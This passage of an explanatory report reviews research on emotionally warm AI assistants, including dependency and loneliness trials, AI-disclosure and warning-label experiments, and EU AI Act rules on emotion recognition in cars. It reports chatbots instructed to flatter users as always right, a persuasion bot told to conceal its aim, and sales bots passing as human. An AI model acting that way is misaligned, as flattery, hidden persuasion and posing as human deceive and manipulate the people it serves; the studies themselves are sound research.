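In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm chatbots and rose by about 0.19 for the cold ones. At that pace the gap would close after about 11 more sessions, though the decline may well level off first. Helpfulness ratings stayed about the same throughout.

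Attachment grew over the same weeks. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues used the ratings for engaging and likeable to measure liking. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how far people agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This sadness increased by about 1.9 points a week on average and rose faster with the warmer chatbots. People's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the warmer chatbots.

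The researchers then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The researchers regard the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. About 4 more people in every 100 fell into this group with warm chatbots than with cold ones. With warm chatbots and emotional topics, about 9 more did than with cold chatbots and politics. But the researchers grouped people only by whether their ratings rose or fell, so someone whose ratings barely changed could count as showing signs of dependency.

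Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot and, with it, some paid work. Because the trial paid people to attend, it cannot show who would have come back without pay.

In their one test of behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and leaving at once. The pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Even so, 44% said goodbye, most often to a chatbot at +0.5. Warm chatbots did not receive more goodbyes on average than cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Nearly 16% of them felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month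 as after a single session, though the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

These results show why a short test overstates how much a warm manner will appeal to people over time. A company that tests a persona in one session would measure the 11-point lead, but most owners would experience a lead closer to 4 points, or less. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which pushes the models towards charm that wears off.

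The extra attachment had no measurable health benefit. At the end of the month, people with warm and cold chatbots scored about the same on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. Warm chatbots left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this effect also faded over the weeks. People who discussed emotional topics finished in slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about policy, though no worse than people who had only one session. Talking about their feelings may have helped them less than an interesting argument would have.

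### Why drivers seemed to move the other way

In Hume AI's four-week car study, the assistant with a personality gained supporters while the plain one lost them. The British trial found a change in the opposite direction, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The warm chatbots in that trial were still ahead in the last session, so most participants might have chosen one if they had been asked to pick.

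One likely reason is that the cold assistants were so different. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to even the coldest chatbot for at least five minutes a day, which gave them a chance to start liking it. Hume's plain assistant offered little conversation to get used to, and a driver who wanted to pass the time had to use the other version.

Memory looks like a less promising explanation than it did from Hume's study alone. In the British trial, people clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but memory made it no more engaging, likeable or helpful. This result may not apply to car assistants, because remembering your usual route saves you effort in a way that remembering your views on housing policy does not.

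Hume's drivers also heard a voice, while the British participants used a text chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers the best comparison of voice and text. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants had a text version, a voice with a neutral, professional manner, or an emotionally engaging voice, which was more expressive in both tone and wording. They spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, a difference of only about 36 seconds between the two voices. Overall daily use barely changed during the month, so there was no sign that people tired of talking, but they had been told to use ChatGPT every day.

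In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people who could adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders reported greater trust in it. If Hume's drivers could pick their version, having that choice may also explain some of their growing fondness.

The British trial is the much stronger study. Its size is known, participants were randomly assigned to chatbots, and 91% of those who began it finished. But it tested set conversations at a screen, so a carmaker would still have to find out whether people tire of a warm voice at the same rate in a car.

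### Human-likeness in ten countries

A persona that appeals to buyers in one country may irritate buyers in another. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) examined this in two experiments, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. All four researchers worked at Google at the time.

In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday matters such as food. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found it more humanlike (4.0 out of 5 on average) than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.3).

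When the questionnaire asked about specific qualities, 78% of participants rated the chatbot as empathetic and 75% as conscious. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, about 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 23% how fast it replied, while 5.5% mentioned empathy and fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. An assistant that replies quickly and follows the conversation may therefore seem more human than one that replies after a pause but sounds sorry.

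The second experiment involved 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied the AI's design and manner separately. The humanlike design had a human name and emoji, an informal tone, and replies of varying speed and length. The sociable manner had empathy, warmth, friendly follow-up questions and a style adapted to the user's. Together, the humanlike design and sociable manner raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

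Making the chatbot more humanlike did not raise trust overall. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot chose how much to give back. People sent about the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. Self-reported trust did not increase overall either. Participants did send more messages to the more humanlike versions, which also wrote more.

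The game measures an unusual kind of trust, because the players knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own points and were relying on its generosity. A driver who takes an exit on the assistant's advice is relying on its competence. But people did not find the humanlike versions more competent or intelligent either, which is consistent with the British finding that warmth made a chatbot no more helpful.

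The averages hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-likeness made people more inclined to trust the chatbot, use it again and see it as a friend. In Japan, the humanlike design without the sociable manner made people less inclined to do all three. The name, the emoji and the chatty style therefore put Japanese participants off, not simulated sympathy. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version. They had planned to include China, but the model was inaccessible there, so the experiments provide no evidence about NIO's home market.

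### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of various activities. The companion was an earlier version of Jessie.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with the AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
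| Chatting with another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion helped about as much as a human stranger, and the small drop after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, but the larger, later experiments also found relief.

In one of these, 314 people talked to the companion every day for a week. Each conversation lowered their loneliness by about 6 points on average. Their loneliness also fell over the week, but no faster than among people who only filled in the questionnaire, so the relief did not visibly add up from day to day. The version in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), therefore describes "momentary reductions" and reports that distraction and talking about oneself cannot fully explain them.

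A further experiment comes closest to testing whether the caring manner is what helps. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. The caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant without emotional responses reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot limited to sums, unit conversions and grammar made no difference. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the formal assistant. In a statistical analysis, this feeling accounted for most of the companion's advantage.

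Studies that last longer and ask about loneliness in general are less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-year students in which two weeks of daily chats with a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student, who could become a friend in person, did become less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

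In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either using the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. Participants who attributed more of a mind to Replika were more likely to say that it had improved their dealings with family and friends, but their scores for social health were no better. De Freitas points out that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which gives little support to fears of addiction.

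Heavy use may have different effects. In the voice trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and links sustained companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with people, though only 37% of the users answered the second survey. Neither result proves that the chatbot caused the harm, because people chose how much to use it, and those whose friendships are failing may turn to a chatbot more.

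The short and long studies are compatible if a conversation eases loneliness for an hour or an evening without changing the circumstances that cause it. An hour's relief is worth having for someone who drives home alone every night. A carmaker could fairly promise that relief, but a claim that the assistant cures loneliness would go well beyond the evidence.

### Which results are about emotion itself

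None of these experiments changed simulated emotion and nothing else. The warm version always differed in other ways too:

| Study | What else came with the emotion |
|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Humour, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure, signs of caring, probably more flattery |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (sociable manner) | Follow-up questions, adaptation to the user's style |
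| Fang and colleagues (engaging voice) | More responsive wording |
| De Freitas and colleagues (caring companion) | A name, a less formal style, no label on each message saying that an AI system had generated it |

The voice trial comes closest to a car's situation because it compared an expressive, engaging voice with a neutral one. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people with either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than people with text, and those with the neutral voice were no lonelier than those with the engaging one. This suggests that speech, rather than emotion, made the difference. People with the engaging voice also depended on the chatbot slightly less than those with text, the reverse of what critics of emotional design would expect. However, these differences are about a tenth of a point or less on four- or five-point scales, and the study had no group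 without AI.

The case for simulated emotion is stronger when the aim is to reduce loneliness. The formal assistant used the same model as the caring companion and could discuss the same subjects, but it made people feel much less heard. But an assistant can show attention without claiming to feel anything. "That sounds exhausting. What happened then?" may make a tired driver feel as heard as "I'm so sad for you" does, though no one in these studies compared the two.

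Researchers could make that comparison with a steering vector. They would train it on pairs of replies with the same advice, length and questions, but with the assistant professing a feeling in only one. They could then increase or decrease how much feeling the assistant professes without changing how attentive it is. A carmaker would need access to the model's internal numbers. It has that access with an open model like Llama, but usually not with one it rents from a supplier.

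## Experiments on telling people that the sympathy comes from a machine

Researchers have tested the machine notice more than the other three disclosures, and their results look contradictory. The notice prevented most of the sales in a telephone campaign but had no measurable effect in two large chatbot experiments in 2026. The main difference between these studies is what people believed before they got the notice.

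### Notices that correct a false belief

*Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 people, who were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human caller or a chatbot. Some of those who got the chatbot learned at the start that it was a machine, some learned later and some never did.

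When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. For example, if 10 in 100 customers would have bought without the disclosure, only about 2 in 100 would buy with it. Customers who were told also became curt, ended the calls much sooner and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

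The damage was smaller when the disclosure came late in the call or when the customer already had experience with AI. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way for companies to limit their losses. It helps customers less, because by then they have heard the whole pitch believing that the caller was a person.

Sympathetic messages also lose some of their effect when people learn that a machine wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people a reply written by either a human or an AI, and labelled it as coming from one or the other. As Labroots (2024) explains, the label was sometimes false, which let the researchers separate its effect from that of the words. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from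 an AI.

The two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, a later paper, notes that people in this experiment felt equally heard by humans and by the AI when the labels were accurate. If a company honestly labels its assistant's sympathy as coming from a machine, that sympathy may therefore lose an advantage over human sympathy but still match it.

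Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, report nine studies with 6,282 participants in all. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label varied. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written, and they felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also felt less empathy and support from the replies.

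The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared emotion and care, such as "I'm sorry the day was hard", rather than practical ones such as "There's a café at the next exit". A notice that the assistant is a machine should therefore weaken the effect of professed feelings more than that of practical help, at least among people who would otherwise have thought they were talking to a human.

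Research on medical advice gives an idea of how large the effect is. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or both. Ratings of empathy were 0.27 standard deviations lower with the AI label than with the human label. At that size, a random person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if labels had no effect. Ratings of reliability dropped by about as much, but people found the advice equally easy to understand. Advice credited to both a human and an AI was rated no better than advice credited to an AI alone.

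All these experiments compare a machine with a supposed human, but a driver knows from the start that the voice in a car belongs to the car.

### Notices that tell people what they already know

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI disclosure notice in late July 2026, the week before an EU duty to inform chatbot users took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and another saw a card labeled "AI-generated" before the conversation and a banner throughout it.

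Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who did not see the notice, and by 13.1 points among those who did. The notice also barely changed how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulated they felt. Nearly 98% of the people who saw the notice remembered it afterwards. The study was large enough to rule out an effect on persuasion of more than 3.7 points in either direction, so this is good evidence that the notice had very little effect.

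The label had little effect because at least 98% of participants knew, even without it, that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* mentions a similar result from the business professor Sandra Matz, in which people who knew that an AI had written a message were as likely to be persuaded as those who thought a human had.

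A second experiment is closer to the sympathetic assistant, because a political argument may depend little on anyone's feelings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to be empathic, acknowledge people's feelings and treat whatever they had done as justified. Three groups each saw a different banner above the chat, and a fourth saw none. The table shows how each of the three differed from the fourth, in standard deviations.

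| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Wish to use it again | Feeling understood and cared for | Belief that one was in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| It's an AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | No clear change | No clear change |
| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | No clear change | No clear change |

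The longer warnings made people a little more suspicious of the chatbot, but those people felt just as cared for and just as sure that they had been right, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

How much emotion a chatbot expresses seems to affect people's empathy more than whether it is presented as human. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports an experiment with about 240 people that varied whether a chatbot had a human identity and how much emotion it expressed. A human identity raised people's average score for understanding the chatbot's supposed feelings from 3.15 to 3.39, while strong emotional expression raised it from 2.96 to 3.58. Emotional expression also had a large effect on how far people shared those feelings, raising that score from 3.26 to 4.77.

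### From one telephone call to years of driving

A customer who answers a sales call usually expects a human. A notice that the caller is a machine corrects that belief, and the customer decides whether to buy a few minutes later, with little else to judge the caller by. A car owner may see a similar notice when setting up the assistant, and then use the assistant on several hundred trips. By then the owner has much better evidence of whether the assistant's advice is good, and the notice adds nothing to that evidence.

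The effect may also shrink as people get used to AI. In the sales calls, customers who had experience with AI reacted less strongly to the notice. Cheryl Wakslak, one of the researchers behind the feeling-heard experiment, said in a press release quoted by Labroots that the experiment's effects may change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even a disclosure that works may become less effective once users have seen it many times.

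A car or home assistant can still be mistaken for a human, as the sales chatbot could, if it telephones a restaurant to book a table. A notice that it is a machine would then tell the person who answers something new, but would be much less useful to the driver who asked for the table.

### Whether reminders help people who are attached

Supporters hope that repeated reminders will stop attachment from growing. New York requires companion chatbots to give one at least every three hours. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Bores, a state lawmaker, argues that a reminder interrupts the process by which some people develop feelings for an AI. On this view, a reminder can work on users who know the companion is a machine but have stopped thinking about it.

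Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Karpas that this misunderstands how people use chatbots. Almost all users know they are talking to an AI, Luria said, but knowing it "doesn't change how our brain works in response". Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* traces this observation to 1966, when people attributed empathy to ELIZA, an early chatbot, even when they knew it was a program.

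Surveys of Replika users support Luria's point. De Freitas reports that users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, although the questions called it an "AI companion" and they evidently knew what it was. They also expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology in the survey, including voice assistants and cars, and expected only the loss of a pet to be worse.

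Two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, go further and argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to create closeness. Reminding them that the listener is a machine might therefore encourage them to confide more and become more attached.

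Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could distress users. Some users take comfort in a companion but are sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder brings that sadness to mind, perhaps when they feel most alone. In the worst case, they fear, someone who learns that the companion cannot be reached in this world may think of suicide. They point to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. In an interview for *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo added that it is unclear whether suicidal thoughts lead to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles cause both.

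The first argument depends on a chain of effects that no one has tested as a whole. Each link is plausible, but a person who already confides in a chatbot because it is a machine may gain little from being told again that it is one. The distress argument is more direct and more serious, although a wish to join a chatbot doesn't show that a reminder caused that wish.

The banner in the conflict experiment stayed on the screen for the whole conversation and did not change how cared for people felt. This is only weak evidence against the hope that reminders weaken attachment and the fear that they hurt attached users, because people had hardly any attachment to the chatbot after only eight messages.

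Neither side appears to have support from a trial of repeated reminders. Researchers could run one by randomly assigning existing users of an app to get reminders or not, and following them for several months. They would have to measure how people feel just after a reminder as well as how attached they are at the end, because a reminder could reduce attachment and still make someone feel worse that evening. UW-Milwaukee reports that Laestadius also wants to know when an app should hold a reminder back. To test this, the trial could send some reminders at fixed times and delay others until the user has changed to a lighter subject.

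Reminders are probably less likely to harm most drivers than people who are in love with an AI companion, since Replika users expected to mourn a car or voice assistant much less than their Replika. Drivers are more likely to be irritated, and perhaps briefly distracted if the reminder comes at a junction.

### Saying that the feelings are simulated

Telling drivers that an assistant is an AI is different from telling them that it doesn't feel sorry, because people can know it is a machine and still wonder whether it feels something. In the month-long British trial, people who used warm chatbots became more inclined to believe that AI has feelings, although they knew throughout that they were talking to an AI. A notice about feelings would at least address that belief.

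None of the experiments above isolates the effect of such a notice. Users might have few misconceptions for it to correct at first, so testing it after a month with a warm assistant would be more useful than testing it on the first day.

The closest substitute for a direct test is the banner that warned people that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot less but felt no less validated. Ibrahim and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which flattery still worked on people who recognised it as insincere. Similarly, a notice that sympathy is simulated may lead drivers to describe the assistant more accurately without making them feel less comforted.

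That result could be good for a lonely driver who knows the kind voice comes from a machine. But if the company used the comfort to sell something, the driver would be worse off, because knowing this would not protect them.

Disclosure is also awkward to word. An assistant that said "I'm sorry the day was hard. I don't feel sorry" would sound sarcastic, and users would soon forget a disclosure in the settings menu. A reply such as "That sounds like a hard day" avoids the problem because it doesn't claim any feeling.

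Voluntary guidance mostly concerns how these systems are designed. IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses the ethics of "emulated empathy" in systems that detect or simulate emotional states. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) recommends that companion chatbots for teenagers have a nuanced emotional personality that does not mislead users about consciousness, feelings or needs. It also advises that the chatbots never show jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves, or use emotional responses to prolong a conversation unnecessarily.

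By this standard, a car assistant could keep its cheerful voice and its jokes, but it would have to drop lines such as "I missed you", at least if a driver might take them literally. Identifying those lines is difficult, because people also say "my phone hates me" without believing it.

In Harvard's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas suggests that regulators require companies to justify any humanlike design in their wellness apps and show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Such a rule wouldn't depend on users reading or remembering a notice, but it would require evidence about benefits, and carmakers have published very little of that for the emotional part of a car assistant's persona.

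### Saying what the sympathy is for

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose had a much larger effect than disclosing that it was an AI. A third group in the political experiment saw the same AI label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions. The instructions named the policy it would argue for and its method of persuasion, and told it to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, half as much as without any notice. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

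People in this group argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but not significantly angrier. They didn't cut the conversation short, and wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. The notice seems to have made them more critical of what the chatbot said.

This disclosure worked where the longer warnings in the conflict experiment had failed, partly because it was more specific. People who read a banner warning that a chatbot "may" flatter can assume that it flatters others, but the card described exactly what the chatbot was about to do. People also find it easier to discount a stranger's case for a policy than praise for their own behaviour.

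A paid coffee suggestion is more like the political argument, because the driver can discount "There's a good café at the next exit" after learning that the café pays for it. The assistant's general warmth is closer to flattery. A driver who has grown fond of the voice might stay fond of it after reading that the carmaker chose it to sell subscriptions.

None of these experiments tested a sales disclosure in a car or home assistant. Customers in the telephone campaign were deciding whether to buy, but they learned only that the caller was a machine. The political experiment did disclose the chatbot's purpose, though to participants who weren't buying anything. Those participants also read that the chatbot had orders to conceal its aim, which sounds much worse than "sponsored", and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the card had the effect. An ordinary "sponsored" label on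 a coffee suggestion would probably have less effect.

Such a label could also make drivers ignore good advice. Someone who has driven for four hours needs a break whether or not a café paid to be suggested. To avoid this, the assistant could recommend the break first and then list several places to stop, marking the sponsored one.

Companies have reasons not to volunteer any of this. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. A Harvard commentary on the studies by Rubin and colleagues warns businesses that even disclosing AI involvement may threaten engagement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a company could state a misleading purpose, and they want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

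### Saying that the car reads moods

None of these experiments told people that a machine was estimating their emotions. Drivers can hardly discover this on their own, so telling them should add more than telling them that the sympathy comes from a machine.

The notice would need a different measure of success, though, because it is meant to let drivers decide whether they want the feature. It could do that without changing how much anyone likes the assistant. A carmaker could show the notice to a random half of new owners, give everyone the same off switch, and compare how many in each group turn the feature off. It could also ask owners a month later whether the car reads their mood and where to turn that off.

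The notice might also change the system's readings of emotion. Drivers who know that the car monitors their voice for anger may speak more calmly to it or stop sighing, which would make the system less accurate for those who had been told.

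## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, already requires some companies to tell people that a machine is estimating their emotions. The Act has detailed rules on inferring emotions but far fewer on simulating them. It doesn't require companies to tell users that an assistant that sounds sorry has no feelings.

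The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. The most relevant are the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the national bodies that enforce the Act will probably start from them.

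### Which systems count as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". In the AI Act, biometric data means personal data that a machine derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, heartbeat or gait. Under EU data protection law, such data is biometric only if it can identify someone. The AI Act has no such condition, so a car system that infers emotions from a driver's face meets the definition whether or not the data can identify the driver.

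The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which came out for consultation in May, contain examples close to four things a car assistant might do:

| What the assistant does | Emotion recognition system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A camera notices drooping eyelids and warns the driver | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A microphone picks up irritation in the driver's tone | Yes | The voice is biometric data and irritation is an emotion |
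| Software finds sadness in a message the driver typed | No | The content of typed text is not biometric data |
| A camera registers a smile and draws no conclusion from it | No | A visible expression is not yet an emotion |

The Commission places driver drowsiness detection outside the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Its example is a car that tracks the driver's posture, facial expression, eye closure and gaze, then alerts the driver or stops the car. The same hardware falls within the definition if its software also looks for anger, as Gentex's cabin cameras were meant to do. Calling the anger an "angry attitude" would not exempt the system, because the Commission rejects that workaround.

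The Commission's closest example to detecting irritation in a voice is a call centre that judges from tone, pitch and volume whether a customer is happy or angry. The Commission also includes a smart watch that monitors its wearer's mood and suggests how to improve it, even if only the wearer sees the result. A carmaker therefore can't avoid the definition of emotion recognition by arguing that it reads the driver's mood only for the driver's benefit.

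The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data. Typed words therefore fall outside it, although typing rhythm would not. Speech is harder to classify. A system that transcribes a driver's speech and guesses the mood from the transcript resembles software that reads typed messages, but a court could decide that it is covered because it processed the driver's voice to produce the transcript. It is harder to argue that a model working directly on the audio falls outside the definition, since it receives the tone together with the words.

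The definition's limit to biometric data has little to do with how much a system learns about someone. It would not cover NOMI recognising a couple's grief for their cat from messages they had shared with it, but it would cover a camera that mistakes a squint for annoyance. The Commission justifies strict treatment on the grounds that the science behind reading emotions from the body is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That is a good reason to distrust the camera, but it doesn't make the inference from the messages any less intimate.

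Detecting a smile falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition only if the software doesn't infer an emotion from it. The same applies to a raised voice or a whisper, so an assistant could whisper back to a whispering driver without inferring anything. The electric-vehicle system of Gkillas and colleagues probably meets the definition, because it labels faces "happy" and speaks when the label changes.

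The definition also depends on the system's purpose, which matters for voice models that pick up tone without anyone asking for it. Under the Act, a product's intended purpose includes what the company states in its promotional and sales material. If a company sells an assistant in the EU with claims like Panos Panay's that Alexa understood he was nervous, the authorities can use those claims as evidence that inferring emotion is one of the assistant's purposes.

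### The delivery driver's van

Article 5 of the Act prohibits several practices, including the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers emotions inferred from facial expressions or voice patterns, unless the system is used for medical or safety reasons. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the exception as limited to systems deployed "solely" for such reasons.

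A delivery driver's van is a workplace, so the employer may not use a microphone to report to the dispatcher how irritated the driver sounds. A camera that detects fatigue is allowed, because detecting fatigue is not emotion recognition under the Act.

A system that detects anger in a driver's voice and suggests a short break is harder to judge, because angry people drive worse and the employer could claim a safety reason. That claim would be much weaker if the employer also used the readings in the driver's performance review. An exempt system is still subject to data protection and employment law, which may restrict it further.

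The van may also come from the factory with a friendly assistant that adapts to the driver's mood. The employer, who decides how to use its vans, would then have to switch that feature off. The manufacturer may not know whether a buyer will use a particular van for deliveries or family trips. The European Commission accepts in its earlier *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that a company selling a general-purpose system may not know where customers will use it. Such a company can exclude the prohibited use in its terms and explain the limits in its instructions, and it should act if it learns of misuse. A manufacturer that markets a vehicle to courier firms would find it hard to claim that it did not expect them to use it for work.

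The ban in education works the same way. A school may use a smart speaker in a classroom to play songs and answer questions, but not to infer from pupils' voices who is bored.

Authorities can fine a company that breaks one of these prohibitions up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a carmaker with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €7 billion.

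### High-risk status from December 2027

Outside work and education, companies may sell emotion recognition systems, but the Act classes them as high-risk. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and allow for human oversight. All these duties apply even if only private individuals use the system. In the Commission's example of an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately, only the provider has duties under the Act.

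These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first substantive amendment to the Act, came into force, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk systems that includes emotion recognition, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

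Until the end of 2027, a carmaker can sell a car that estimates its driver's mood without meeting the high-risk requirements. The ban on emotion recognition at work and the duty to inform people apply in the meantime. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will get special treatment under those rules, but the duty to inform will still cover them.

The Commission has been somewhat inconsistent about which emotion recognition systems are high-risk. Its May draft allowed for the exemption in Article 6(3), under which a provider can document that its system is not high-risk and register it in a public EU database. In July, the Commission wrote that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless the Act prohibits them. The difference may matter little for cars, because systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate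 someone's characteristics, and estimating a driver's mood very probably qualifies. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

### Who must inform a passenger in a family car

Article 50(3) has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the deployer of an emotion recognition system to tell everyone exposed to it, including children, that the system is operating, no later than their first exposure. The AI Act doesn't require the deployer to explain why it uses the system, though data protection law may. The duty also covers companies that record people first and analyse their emotions later.

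Suppose a mother drives her son and his friend in a car that estimates everyone's mood from their voices and faces. The friend has never been in the car before, so somebody should tell him that it does this.

His friend's mother doesn't have to inform the boy because she isn't a deployer, which the Act defines as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The carmaker is the provider, and Article 50(3) puts no duty on providers. If the carmaker only sells the car, then on a literal reading nobody has to inform him.

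However, a company can be both provider and deployer. The European Commission writes in its July guidelines that having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. Technical control is not essential. If the carmaker receives the mood readings and uses them to improve the assistant or to choose which offers to make, there is a good argument that it is using the system for its own purposes and must inform everyone in the car.

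The argument is weaker if the readings never leave the vehicle, as in the system of Gkillas and colleagues. Passengers may therefore have less right to know about a system that better protects their privacy.

| Situation | Who must probably inform the passengers |
|---|---|
| Family car, carmaker receives and uses the mood readings | The carmaker |
| Family car, readings stay in the car | Possibly nobody |
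| Taxi | The taxi firm, or the driver if self-employed |

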